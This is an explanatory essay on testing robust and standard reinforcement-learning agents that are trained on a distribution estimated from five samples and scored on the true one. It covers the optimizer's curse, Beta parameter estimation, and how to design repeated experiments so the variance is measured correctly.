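# Evaluating robust and standard reinforcement-learning agents trained on an estimated distribution and tested on the true one

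## The two distributions and the two agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The experience often comes from a model of the world, because practice in the world itself can be slow or dangerous. That model is an estimate from data, so it will be wrong to some degree. A standard agent trains as if the estimate were right, while a robust agent trains against the worst case among models close to it. An experimenter can compare the two by training both on the same estimate and scoring them in the world that produced the data. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, ran this comparison on a small gambling game in which each agent's model comes from five observations.

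### A small decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates it with a problem that has three situations, or states: a start, a good state and a bad state. At the start the agent has two actions, which can be pictured as a left door and a right door. The left door leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise. The right door leads to the good state with probability 1 − p and to the bad state otherwise. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives none, and both lead back to the start. The numbers p and 1 − p are transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each possible next state from a given state and action.

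A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. The discounted reward is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) once for every step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and p is 0.6. An agent that always takes the left door receives an expected reward of 0.6 one step later and returns to the start one step after that, so the value v of the start satisfies v = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81v, which gives v ≈ 2.84. Always taking the right door gives v ≈ 1.89.

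The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterward. Here the left door has a Q-value of 2.84 and the right door 2.66. The gap is narrow because one bad choice affects only one round. An agent with the correct Q-function can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning algorithms estimate this function from experience. A Deep Q-Network (DQN), the standard agent in the gambling game, stores the estimate in a neural network. Lu and colleagues call their robust version Robust DQN (RDQN).

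### What the agent trains on and what it meets

So far p was given, but in practice it has to be estimated. The true distribution is the set of probabilities that govern the environment in which the agent is tested. The reference distribution is the estimate on which the agent trains. If someone opens the left door five times and finds the good state three times, the natural reference distribution has p = 0.6, though the true value could easily be 0.5 or 0.8. Those five observations are the initial samples.

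Estimation error is the part of the gap that comes from having too few data. An estimate of p from five observations is poor, but five thousand would give a good one. Misspecification means that the model belongs to the wrong family. Suppose the odds behind the left door in fact depend on what happened in the previous round. A model with one fixed p cannot represent that, and more observations only make its estimate of p more precise, even though no single value of p is correct. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, stress that this second error remains even with an infinitely large dataset. They also point to a less obvious source of error, regularisation, which deliberately shrinks estimates to prevent overfitting and so biases a model fitted to finite data even when the family is right.

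Real applications tend to mix these errors. Lu and colleagues train agents on a stock-market simulator and say it may differ from the real market because of missing features, an overly simple model and changes in market behaviour. In their gambling game, the agent knows the correct family of distributions but not its parameters, so the game tests robustness to estimation error, not misspecification.

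### Why an optimised estimate disappoints

The standard agent maximises expected discounted reward on the supposition that the reference distribution P̂ is correct:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy and r_t is the reward at step t. Taking the maximum over policies can make the estimated reward too high on average. Suppose p is exactly 0.5, so that the two doors are equally good, and the agent's model comes from five observations of the left door. The estimate for each door is correct on average, but the agent takes whichever door looks better, and with an odd number of observations one of them always does. That door's estimated chance of leading to the good state is 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which occur in 20, 10 and 2 of the 32 equally likely sequences, so the average estimate is 0.6875. In the world, the agent reaches the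 good state half the time. With γ at 0.9, the average discounted reward is 3.26 in training on the reference and 2.37 in the world.

Selecting an action introduces a bias even though each estimate is unbiased, because the agent favours the action whose value the data happened to overstate. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the larger of two estimates is at least the larger of their averages. Smith and Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Others call it the winner's curse, and Bastani and colleagues credit Harrison and March with describing it in 1984.

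Using a model to evaluate a policy can greatly overstate the policy's benefit. Bastani and colleagues simulated the problem of matching refugees to cities, and built the simulation so that no matching policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual method fits a model, optimises a policy on it and then uses a model to estimate how good the policy is. In this simulation, it estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem, from the same kind of method, ranged from 22% to 75%. (One of the teams behind those estimates has since produced new ones without relying on a model.) Fitting a second model to separate data, so that the policy and its evaluation do not share the same noise, did not solve the problem, because both models can share a bias. This is a strong reason to evaluate an agent outside its own model.

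An agent can make an inflated forecast without making a bad decision, however. When the two doors are equally good, it loses no reward whichever it picks. If p is 0.6, the five observations favor the wrong door about 32% of the time, and the agent then loses reward. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly distinguishes overvaluing the chosen option from regret, and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to reduce. For a comparison of two agents, the lost reward matters more than the forecast.

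### The robust objective

The robust agent replaces the single reference distribution with an ambiguity set, the set of all distributions within some distance ε of the reference. It then maximises the reward it would get under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{B}_{\varepsilon}(\hat P)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The radius ε sets how cautious the robust agent is. When ε is zero, the ambiguity set contains only the reference distribution, so the robust objective equals the standard one.

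All this needs a notion of distance between distributions, and a common choice is the Wasserstein distance. Think of a probability distribution as a heap of sand. The Wasserstein distance between two heaps is the least work that turns one into the other, where work means the amount of sand times the distance it travels. In symbols,

$$W(P_1,P_2) = \inf_{\kappa \in \Pi(P_1,P_2)} \int \lVert x-y\rVert \, d\kappa(x,y)$$

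where each κ is a transport plan that specifies how much probability goes from x to y. Lu and colleagues train with a smoothed variant, the Sinkhorn distance. One attraction of the Wasserstein distance is that the ambiguity set can include outcomes to which the reference gives no probability at all. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, describe this as robustness, in a sense, to unseen data.

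In the doors example, we can compute the distance between two distributions by placing the good state at 1 on a line and the bad state at 0. Lowering the probability of the good state from 0.6 to 0.5 moves 0.1 of probability mass a distance of 1, so the two distributions are 0.1 apart. A radius of 0.1 around a reference of 0.6 therefore includes every probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

This would not change the agent's choice between the doors, because the worst case takes 0.1 off both. Caution alters behaviour only when some actions are more exposed to error than others. Suppose the agent can also pass, for a certain reward of 0.55 per round. With a reference of 0.6, the standard agent takes the left door, while the robust agent values that door at 0.5 and passes. Passing earns 0.05 more per round than the left door if the true value is 0.5, but 0.25 less if it is 0.8. Whether caution helps depends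 on how often the data make a gamble look better than it is and on how much a mistaken gamble loses, which is why the gambling game lets the agent abstain and multiplies its losses by a penalty factor.

### Four scores from two agents and two distributions

Testing two agents on two distributions gives four scores, and Lu and colleagues report all of them for the gambling game. The figures below are average rewards per step over 100 repetitions. Each repetition used five fresh initial samples and a penalty factor of 5, and the robust agent's radius was 0.1.

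| | Tested on the reference distribution | Tested on the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (DQN) | 0.077 | 0.032 |
| Robust agent (RDQN) | 0.058 | 0.047 |

The standard agent's score on the reference is what a developer would see before releasing it. If training has gone well, no other agent should score much higher there, so the score is mainly a check on training. It is also inflated. Lu and colleagues estimate that a policy built with full knowledge of the true distribution, their stand-in for the best possible policy, earns about 0.073 per step in the true world, and the standard agent averages more than that in its own models.

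The robust agent's score on the reference shows how much caution lowers performance when the estimate is correct. Subtracting the published means gives a difference of 0.019 per step. This difference may not be due to caution alone, because a robust agent that had trained badly would show the same kind of shortfall.

Only the agents' scores on the true distribution can show which agent is better, and there the robust agent earns 0.015 more per step. When moved from the reference distribution to the true one, the standard agent loses about 58% of its score and the robust agent about 19% (all three figures are calculated from the published means). The size of the fall helps to diagnose how far an agent relied on errors in its model. A smaller fall does not prove that an agent is robust, because an agent that always abstained would score zero on both distributions and lose nothing.

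The robust agent trained to maximize reward under the worst distribution in its ambiguity set, but none of the four scores measures that. The true distribution is rarely the worst one, so the test shows whether training for the worst case also leads to good performance in more ordinary conditions. The experimenters can run this test only because they specified the true distribution themselves. A developer with a real problem and five observations can fill in only the reference column.

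### Testing on hand-made perturbations

Another way to test robustness does without initial samples altogether. Sinha and colleagues trained a regular and a robust agent in a simulator to balance a pole on a moving cart, and then changed the physics by hand. They halved and doubled the mass of the pole, did the same to its length, and made gravity five times weaker and five times stronger. Each attempt ended after 400 steps at the latest. On the original physics and the three easier variants, both agents lasted for practically all 400 steps. On the harder variants they came apart:

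| Change to the simulator | Regular agent, mean steps | Robust agent, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These differences show that the robust agent tolerates three particular changes far better, but not how likely those changes are. Few engineers will be wrong about gravity by a factor of five, and an average over the seven environments would mostly reflect which environments the experimenters chose.

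When the model is estimated from initial samples, its errors are of the kind and frequency that sampling produces. An average over many repetitions therefore estimates how well the whole procedure, from sampling through training, performs in that environment. However, this approach tests a narrower range of errors. It doesn't cover changes in the environment after the samples were taken, and hand-made perturbations are better for testing those.

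### Early work

The theory of robust Markov decision processes is older than its deep-learning versions. Lu and colleagues credit its foundations to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and Grand-Clément says the field has been active since about then. The two papers showed that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an agent can work out the worst case one step at a time. It calculates the robust value of a state from the robust values of the states that may come next, just as in the ordinary theory. This relies on a condition called rectangularity, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action does not constrain the worst distribution for another. The methods also needed the reference probabilities written out in full, so they were more useful for planning than for learning.

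Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, removed that last requirement with a robust form of Q-learning that works from sampled transitions. Their experiments are an early case of training on a wrong model and testing on the true environment. They corrupted standard test problems, including cart-pole, so that each action had a small probability of sending the system to a random state. They trained robust and standard learners on the corrupted versions and evaluated both on the true ones. They reported cumulative reward and the probability that it reached each threshold. They chose the size of the ambiguity set by cross-validation, and they concede that average scores varied erratically with its size because their search used a small sample.

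Roy and colleagues knew exactly how their model was wrong because they had added the noise themselves. In the gambling game, the error comes from the five initial samples and changes each time they are redrawn.

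## Inferring a reference distribution from five samples

In the gambling game, the agent learns only two numbers from data and knows everything else in advance, so we can trace how an unlucky set of samples leads to a bad bet.

### The rules of the game

The state of the game is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the current number and can bet that the next one will be higher (action 1), bet that it will be lower (action −1) or pass (action 0). A correct bet wins the distance between the two numbers, and a wrong bet loses that distance multiplied by the penalty factor M. In the revised paper, Lu and colleagues write the reward for action a, when the state moves from x₀ to x₁, as

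$$r(x_0,a,x_1) = a(x_1-x_0)\left(1+(M-1)\,\mathbf{1}_{a(x_1-x_0)\le 0}\right)$$

where the indicator **1** equals one when the bet fails to win and zero otherwise. An agent that bets up at 0.45 and then sees 0.60 wins 0.15. If it sees 0.30 instead, it loses 0.15 when M is 1 and 0.75 when M is 5. The first version of the paper printed the formula as Ma(x₁ − x₀), which multiplies gains as well as losses. M would then change only the scale of the rewards, and the same policy would be best for every M. The surrounding text already applied M to negative rewards alone, so the revision brings the formula into line with it.

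The numbers come from Beta distributions, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and its density at x is proportional to x^(α−1)(1 − x)^(β−1). The mean is α/(α + β), so raising α moves the distribution toward 1 and raising β moves it toward 0. The sum α + β is called the concentration here because a larger sum gives a narrower distribution around the mean.

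In the true distribution, the first state comes from Beta(1.2, 2), which has a mean of 0.375. If the agent passes, the next state comes from Beta(1.2, 2) again. If it bets, the parameters for the next state become

$$\alpha = g(1.2 - a x_0), \qquad \beta = g(2 + a(1-x_0)), \qquad g(z)=\ln(1+e^{z})$$

The softplus function g keeps both parameters positive. It returns roughly z when z is large and a small positive number when z is negative. Each shift starts from 1.2 and 2, so the effects of successive bets do not accumulate.

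Each bet makes its own loss more likely. A bet up lowers α and raises β, which makes a low number more likely, and a bet down does the opposite. From state 0.45, the next state averages 0.375 after a pass, 0.30 after a bet up and 0.52 after a bet down. Both bets lose on average, so the agent should pass. (These figures, and those below for particular states and samples, are calculated from the rules of the game and do not appear in the paper.)

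When M is 1, betting up has a positive expected reward in states below about 0.31, and betting down has one in states above about 0.52. These thresholds are based only on the next step's reward, as are the actions in Lu and colleagues' benchmark policy. A larger M widens the middle range of states where passing is best.

### What the agent knows

The agent knows that the first state follows a Beta distribution and how bets shift the parameters, but it does not know the parameter values, 1.2 and 2. Before the game starts, it receives five samples from the initial distribution, estimates the two parameters, and puts the estimates into the rules above to get its reference distribution. Since the family and the shifts are correct, the only error in the reference distribution comes from estimating the parameters.

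None of the five samples shows what happens after a bet. The agent does not need such data because it knows the shifts, but an error in its two estimates then affects every state and action. The robust agent's ambiguity set is rectangular, so it assumes the worst case separately for each state and action. It therefore guards against many combinations of errors that no set of five samples could produce.

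### The method of moments

Lu and colleagues estimate the parameters by the method of moments, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1894. The method picks the distribution whose mean and variance equal those of the samples. For a Beta distribution with mean m, the variance is

$$v = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)} = \frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The second form follows because α/(α + β) is m and β/(α + β) is 1 − m. Solving for the concentration, and then splitting it in the proportions m and 1 − m, gives the estimates:

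$$\hat\alpha+\hat\beta = \frac{m(1-m)}{v}-1, \qquad \hat\alpha = m\,(\hat\alpha+\hat\beta), \qquad \hat\beta = (1-m)(\hat\alpha+\hat\beta)$$

*Predicting Credit Default Probabilities Using Bayesian Statistics and Monte Carlo Simulations* (2021) derives the same formula for α by substituting one moment equation into the other.

With only five samples, it matters whether the sample variance is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations from the mean by n or by n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 makes the estimate correct on average. Chen and Xiao (2022), in *Novel Closed-form Point Estimators for the Beta Distribution*, use a version equivalent to dividing by n. Lu and colleagues do not specify their choice in their description of the game. The examples below use n − 1 unless otherwise noted.

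### A spread-out draw and a clustered draw

Suppose the five samples are 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.38 and their variance is 0.0630, so the estimated concentration is (0.38 × 0.62)/0.0630 − 1, or about 2.74. The reference distribution is Beta(1.04, 1.70), which is close to the true Beta(1.2, 2).

Now suppose the samples are 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The mean is 0.56 and the variance only 0.00925. The concentration comes out at 25.6, eight times the true value of 3.2, and the reference distribution is Beta(14.4, 11.3). In state 0.45, the two agents would expect the following averages for the next state:

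| Action in state 0.45 | Truth, Beta(1.2, 2) | Spread-out samples, Beta(1.04, 1.70) | Clustered samples, Beta(14.4, 11.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Pass | 0.375 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Bet up | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The agent with the spread-out samples expects to lose on a bet in either direction, so it passes. The agent with the clustered samples expects the number to rise to about 0.54 if it bets up. Its reference distribution is so narrow that it assigns a large loss little probability, and even with M at 5 it expects to gain about 0.05 from the next step. Under the true distribution, the same bet loses 0.89 on average, which is about what the benchmark policy earns in twelve steps at its average of about 0.073 per step.

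Much of this mistake comes from the narrowness of the reference, and not only from its mean, which is too high by 0.185. An agent with the same wrong mean of 0.56 but the correct concentration of 3.2 would expect the next state to be about 0.43 after betting up, and would turn the bet down even with no extra penalty on losses. Narrowness matters because a bet shifts the distribution's parameters by a fixed amount. Subtracting 0.45 from a parameter of 1.2 changes the distribution a good deal, but subtracting it from 14.4 hardly changes it. The agent with the clustered samples has therefore underestimated how far its own bets move the odds against it.

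A fit that is too narrow can also cause a bad bet even when its mean is exactly right. With a mean of 0.375 and a concentration of 25.6, an agent in state 0.45 would expect a bet down to lead to about 0.39. If M is 1, it would take that bet, but the next state would average 0.52 under the true distribution.

The clustered draw is extreme. About a quarter of the true probability lies between 0.45 and 0.70, so all five samples land there in roughly one game in a thousand. A less extreme draw can cause the same mistake in fewer states.

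### How large the error is

Beta(1.2, 2) has a standard deviation of 0.236, so the mean of five independent samples has a standard error of 0.236/√5, or 0.106, which is more than a quarter of the true mean. By a normal approximation, the sample mean is off by more than 0.106 in about a third of games and is at least 0.56 in about 4% of them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means, so the reference fitted to the clustered samples lies at least 0.185 from the truth, well outside a radius of 0.1.

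The sample mean is correct on average, but any one estimate can be too high, which makes the agent too willing to bet up, or too low, which makes it too willing to bet down. Either error can lose the agent money, because both bets lose in a wide middle range of the true distribution.

The estimated distribution tends to be too narrow. One reason is that dividing by n when computing the variance gives an estimate that averages only 80% of the true variance when n is five. Dividing by n − 1 removes this bias, but the concentration is still too high on average because its formula divides by the variance. A variance estimate that is too small raises the concentration by more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers it. This is another instance of Jensen's inequality, which also underlies the optimizer's curse.

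This effect can be strong. With five observations from a normal distribution, the reciprocal of the sample variance is on average exactly twice the reciprocal of the true variance, and the sample variance is below the true variance 59% of the time. The figures are different for Beta samples, but the mechanism is the same. Intuitively, five samples will often miss the tails of a distribution, and the fit then underestimates the probability of values there.

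Even twenty samples can give a poor estimate of a distribution. The documentation for *ebeta*, a function in the R package EnvStats, includes an example that draws twenty samples from Beta(2, 4). Fitting them by maximum likelihood (described below) gives about Beta(5.4, 11.8). The fitted mean of 0.31 is close to the true 0.33, but the fitted standard deviation of 0.11 is well below the true 0.18 (calculated from the parameters).

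*Inflated Beta Distributions* (2007) found a similar contrast in simulated Beta samples with extra zeros mixed in, using 5,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes, starting at ten. Estimates of the overall mean were almost unbiased except in very small samples, but estimates of the concentration could be considerably biased in small samples. The bias was much worse for a moment estimator than for maximum likelihood.

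### When the formulas break down

The moment formulas give a valid Beta distribution only if the sample variance is positive and less than m(1 − m), where m is the sample mean. If the variance is computed with divisor n, samples strictly between 0 and 1 always meet the upper limit, so the formulas fail only when all the samples are equal. With divisor n − 1, they can also fail when the samples cluster near both ends of the interval. For example, the samples 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.97 and 0.98 give a concentration of −0.12, but a Beta distribution's concentration must be positive. The agent will practically never get such samples from Beta(1.2, 2), which puts very little probability near 1.

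The more likely problem is samples that lie very close together. As their variance approaches zero, the estimated concentration grows without limit. The formulas still return two positive numbers, so no error signals that the fitted distribution is far too narrow.

### Maximum likelihood

The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed samples most probable. Lu and colleagues prefer moments, citing a 2023 comparison by Ali, Akanihu and Felix that they say showed better performance in small samples. But Dishon and Weiss (1980), in *Small sample comparison of estimation methods for the beta distribution*, concluded from simulations that the known advantage of maximum likelihood in large samples carries over to small ones.

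Chen and Xiao tested samples of five, ten and twenty. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting and measured the error in the estimate of α. The moment estimates generally had the largest bias and error of the four methods they compared. Their simulations are the better guide to the gambling game because they include its sample size of five. The results do not support the stated reason for using moments.

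No formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, so a computer has to search for it, and the search can fail. Chen and Xiao's search occasionally failed, most often with small samples. With five observations from Beta(3, 0.5), it found no answer in 3.7% of cases. According to earlier work they cite, most search algorithms fail when the geometric mean of the samples plus the geometric mean of one minus each sample exceeds 0.95. This sum is 1 when all the samples are equal. It is 0.88 for the spread-out draw and 0.98 for the clustered draw.

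Owen's *Parameter Estimation for the Beta Distribution* reports the same difficulty with a real dataset of twenty radiation exposures. Moments performed well, and Owen thought maximum likelihood probably would have too if its search had not been so sensitive to its starting point. This sensitivity is a better reason than accuracy to use moments in the gambling game, because the experiment has to fit a new distribution in every game without anyone supervising the fit.

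Chen and Xiao offer a way around the search. One of their two estimators keeps the sample mean but replaces the variance with a quantity based on logarithms:

$$\hat\alpha+\hat\beta = \frac{1}{\operatorname{cov}(x,\ln x)+\operatorname{cov}(1-x,\ln(1-x))}$$

The covariances here are sample covariances with divisor n. In their simulations this formula performed almost identically to maximum likelihood, and it gives an answer whenever at least two samples differ. Applying all these methods to the two draws gives the following fits:

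| Method | Spread-out samples | Clustered samples |
|---|---|---|
| Moments, dividing by n − 1 | Beta(1.04, 1.70) | Beta(14.4, 11.3) |
| Moments, dividing by n | Beta(1.40, 2.28) | Beta(18.1, 14.2) |
| Maximum likelihood | Beta(1.61, 2.58) | Beta(18.1, 14.2) |
| Logarithm formula | Beta(1.54, 2.51) | Beta(18.1, 14.2) |

Every method gives a reasonable estimate for the spread-out samples and a far too narrow one for the clustered samples. Maximum likelihood would have led the agent to the same bad bet in state 0.45. On these draws, the choice of divisor matters about as much as the choice of method, and which samples were drawn matters far more than either. The estimation error in α also only imperfectly predicts how well an agent will play. For example, an estimate of 18 is further from the true value than an estimate of 14, but both lead to nearly the same bets.

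Correcting the bias of maximum likelihood would help only in part. *Nearly Unbiased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for the Beta Distribution* (2010) compared three corrections across 36 parameter settings and found that corrections derived by formula considerably outperformed numerical ones. Such a correction improves the estimates on average, but it does not show whether five particular samples are close together because the distribution is narrow or by chance.

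### Keeping the uncertainty

All these methods return a single pair of parameters without showing how uncertain that estimate is. A Bayesian analysis keeps this information by starting with a prior, which gives a weight to each possible pair of parameters, and multiplying each weight by the probability of the observed samples under that pair. The resulting weights form the posterior.

A simplified case shows how accounting for uncertainty about the distribution could change a bet. Suppose the only candidates are Beta(14.4, 11.3) and the wider Beta(5, 5), with equal prior weights. The clustered samples are about 4.7 times as probable under Beta(14.4, 11.3), so the posterior gives it 83% of the weight and Beta(5, 5) 17%. With M at 5, betting up in state 0.45 gains about 0.05 on average under the narrow candidate and loses about 0.24 under the wide one, so the weighted average is close to zero.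 An agent that took the uncertainty into account would have almost no reason to bet, even with the same five samples and no ambiguity set.

Uncertainty can also be expressed with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data with replacement and refits the distribution to each new dataset. *Bivariate beta distribution* (2023) used it alongside Bayesian estimates in 1,000 simulations of a related two-variable problem, and concluded that both gave good interval estimates. The bootstrap would help less with the clustered draw, because it can only reuse values between 0.45 and 0.70. No resampled dataset can have a standard deviation above 0.14, whereas the true value is 0.236.

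A Bayesian agent can consider wider distributions, but only as far as its prior allows. Software such as *Estimation Parameter Beta* lets the user set the prior from data or subjective judgement. With five samples, the choice of prior can easily determine whether the agent bets. A prior that put most of its weight on very large concentrations would leave the agent nearly as overconfident as before.

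Lu and colleagues gave both agents the same moment estimate, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but only the robust agent allows for error in the estimate. They did not test an ordinary agent trained on a posterior. Such an agent might gain some of the robust agent's advantage in this game without training against a worst case.

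## Repeating the whole game

A standard agent would have a nearly correct model if trained on the spread-out samples but would make costly bets if trained on the clustered ones, so a single game is poor evidence about a training method. Lu and colleagues repeat the whole process, from drawing the samples to the final test, 100 times for each agent and compare the averages.

### The procedure

For each agent, the experiment runs as follows:

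1. Draw five new initial samples.
2. Infer the reference distribution from them.
3. Train the agent on the reference distribution.
4. Let the trained agent play 10,000 steps in each of 100 independent environments that follow the true distribution.
5. Average the resulting one million rewards to get the score for this game.
6. Return to step 1 until there are 100 scores.

The published means and standard deviations describe these 100 scores. The design is nested, with each environment belonging to one trained agent and each agent to one draw of five samples.

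### What counts as one observation

Treating the experiment's 100 million rewards per agent as 100 million independent observations would be a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error. The packets share one network layout and one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so the student has observed a single experimental unit a million times.

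The million rewards in a game are related in the same way because they all come from one agent. If its five samples were unrepresentative, it makes the same bad bets in all 100 environments.

An experimenter measuring how well one trained agent plays can treat each environment as an observation, because each is a fresh test of that agent. Testing a claim about a training method requires fresh samples and fresh training, which change only from one game to the next, so each game is one observation. Krishnamachari advises reducing each independent run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers, and Lu and colleagues do this.

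When the penalty factor is 5, the standard agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.063 across games, so the mean of 100 games has a standard error of 0.063/√100, or 0.0063. Treating the 10,000 environment averages as independent would give a standard error of about 0.0006, which is ten times too small.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose an experimenter draws samples for G games, trains K agents on each draw, and tests each agent in E environments. The average reward in one environment can be written as

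$$Y_{gke} = \mu + S_g + T_{gk} + P_{gke}$$

Here μ is the average over all possible games, S is the effect of the five samples, T is the effect of luck in training, and P is the effect of luck while playing the test. If the three effects are uncorrelated, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{samples}}}{G} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{GK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{play}}}{GKE}$$

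Each variance is divided by the number of independent draws the experiment makes from that source of randomness. Lu and colleagues use G = 100 and E = 100, and describe one training run per game, so K = 1.

The last term, luck in play, is small. With a penalty factor of 5, every reward lies between −5 and 1, so the standard deviation cannot exceed 3, half the range. Averaging 10,000 rewards reduces this to at most 0.03, and averaging over 100 environments reduces it to 0.003. These figures treat successive rewards as independent, which is not quite true because each bet starts from the state where the last one ended, but the dependence should fade quickly. Luck in play therefore accounts for at most about 0.2% of the variance in the standard agent's scores and 3% in the robust agent's.

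Longer tests would therefore help little, and they would not change the first term at all, because it contains neither K nor E. An experimenter who trained ten agents on every draw and tested each for a year would still have only 100 draws of five samples.

### Unlucky samples or an unlucky training run

When K is 1, each draw of samples gets only one training run, so evaluators cannot separate luck in the samples from luck in training. The standard agent's variance of about 0.0040 (0.063 squared) is the sum of the variances from these two sources. An agent that scores −0.1 may have had misleading samples, or its training may have gone wrong on good ones.

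*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several sources of randomness in training: the initial weights of the network, the agent's exploration, the order of stored experience and even small differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign of it.

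This confounding does not invalidate the comparison of means. The spread between games includes both kinds of luck, so a standard error based on it is correct. But the confounding does make the result harder to explain. The game is meant to test robustness to errors in the reference distribution, but if most of the standard agent's bad games came from failed training runs, the robust agent's advantage would be due to steadier training. The standard agent would then gain little from more initial samples, but might improve a lot with a better optimiser.

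Training luck can be large enough to matter. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained agents on a simulated medical problem in which a particular sequence of treatments brings lasting recovery. They trained and tested in the same environment, so estimation error played no part. They tested the policy of one agent, a DQN that could see the last four observations, at 501 points during training. In 39 of the 50 training runs, the share of test episodes in which the policy triggered the recovery fell at least once from 90% or more to 20% or less over the last 20 of these points. The score of such an agent depends heavily on when training stops. The gambling game is much simpler, and its agents may train far more reliably, but the published scores do not show whether they do.

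Training K agents with different seeds on each draw of five samples would separate the variance due to the samples from the variance due to training. Agents trained on the same draw differ only through luck in training (and a negligible amount of luck in play), so the variance within draws estimates σ²(training). The averages for different draws vary for both reasons, and their variance estimates σ²(samples) + σ²(training)/K. Subtracting the within-draw variance divided by K leaves an estimate of σ²(samples).

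Suppose an experimenter trains two agents per draw and finds a variance of 0.0010 within draws and 0.0035 between the draw averages. The sampling variance is then 0.0035 − 0.0010/2 = 0.0030, so the samples account for three quarters of the total variance of 0.0040. Skipping the subtraction would overstate their share, because an average of two runs still contains some randomness from training.

A simpler check would be to train a few dozen agents on the true distribution. This removes estimation error, so any spread in their scores beyond the small amount due to play must come from training. The check could miss instability that appears only with badly fitted references, such as the very narrow one from the clustered samples.

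### Dividing a fixed budget

Additional training runs take computing time that the experimenter could use for additional games. In a well-studied version of this problem in finance, analysts estimate the risk of a portfolio by simulating many market scenarios and then many possible outcomes within each scenario. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) describes the standard procedure, in which the budget is the number of outer scenarios times the number of inner replications. In the gambling game, a draw of five samples corresponds to an outer scenario, and a training run corresponds to an inner replication.

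The best way to divide the training runs depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate. With a fixed total of GK runs, only the first term in the variance formula for the mean score depends on the division, and it shrinks as G grows. To estimate the mean score, the experimenter should therefore use a new draw for every training run, as Lu and colleagues do. The table shows the standard error of the mean for 100 training runs under two hypothetical splits of the standard agent's variance.

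| Division of 100 training runs | Samples cause 75% of the variance | Samples cause 25% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 draws, 1 run each | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 50 draws, 2 runs each | 0.0084 | 0.0071 |
| 20 draws, 5 runs each | 0.0126 | 0.0089 |

Drawing five numbers from a Beta distribution costs nothing. Where new data are expensive, repeated training makes more sense. If a new draw costs c times as much as a training run, minimising the variance for a given budget gives

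$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{samples}}}}$$

With equal variances and a dataset that costs as much as sixteen training runs, the experimenter should train four agents on each dataset.

Estimating how much of the variance comes from the samples requires at least two runs on some draws. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) studies this kind of estimate and finds that the best way to divide the budget between new draws and repeated runs depends on the share being estimated. If the samples cause nearly all the variance, most of the budget should go to new draws. Since the share isn't known in advance, a small pilot with two runs per draw is a sensible start.

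It is harder to estimate how often the samples alone cause an agent to fail, for example the proportion of draws on which the average trained agent loses money. Randomness in training spreads out the estimated averages, which distorts this proportion unless there are many runs per draw. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) reports that, for problems of this type, the number of scenarios should grow as the budget to the power 2/3 and the number of inner runs as the budget to the power 1/3. Taken literally, this means 1,000 training runs would be split into 100 draws with ten runs each, but the rule only describes growth rates, and the constants it leaves out could change these numbers considerably.

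The same work cites a better rate for cases where the average outcome changes smoothly from one scenario to the next. Almost the whole budget can then go to new scenarios, because neighbouring scenarios provide information about each other. The gambling game looks well suited to this because the five samples affect training only through the two fitted parameters, so draws with similar fits should produce similar agents. Without any new training, one could fit a smooth surface to the 100 existing scores as a function of the two parameters. The surface would estimate the effect of the samples, and the scatter around it would mostly be training luck.

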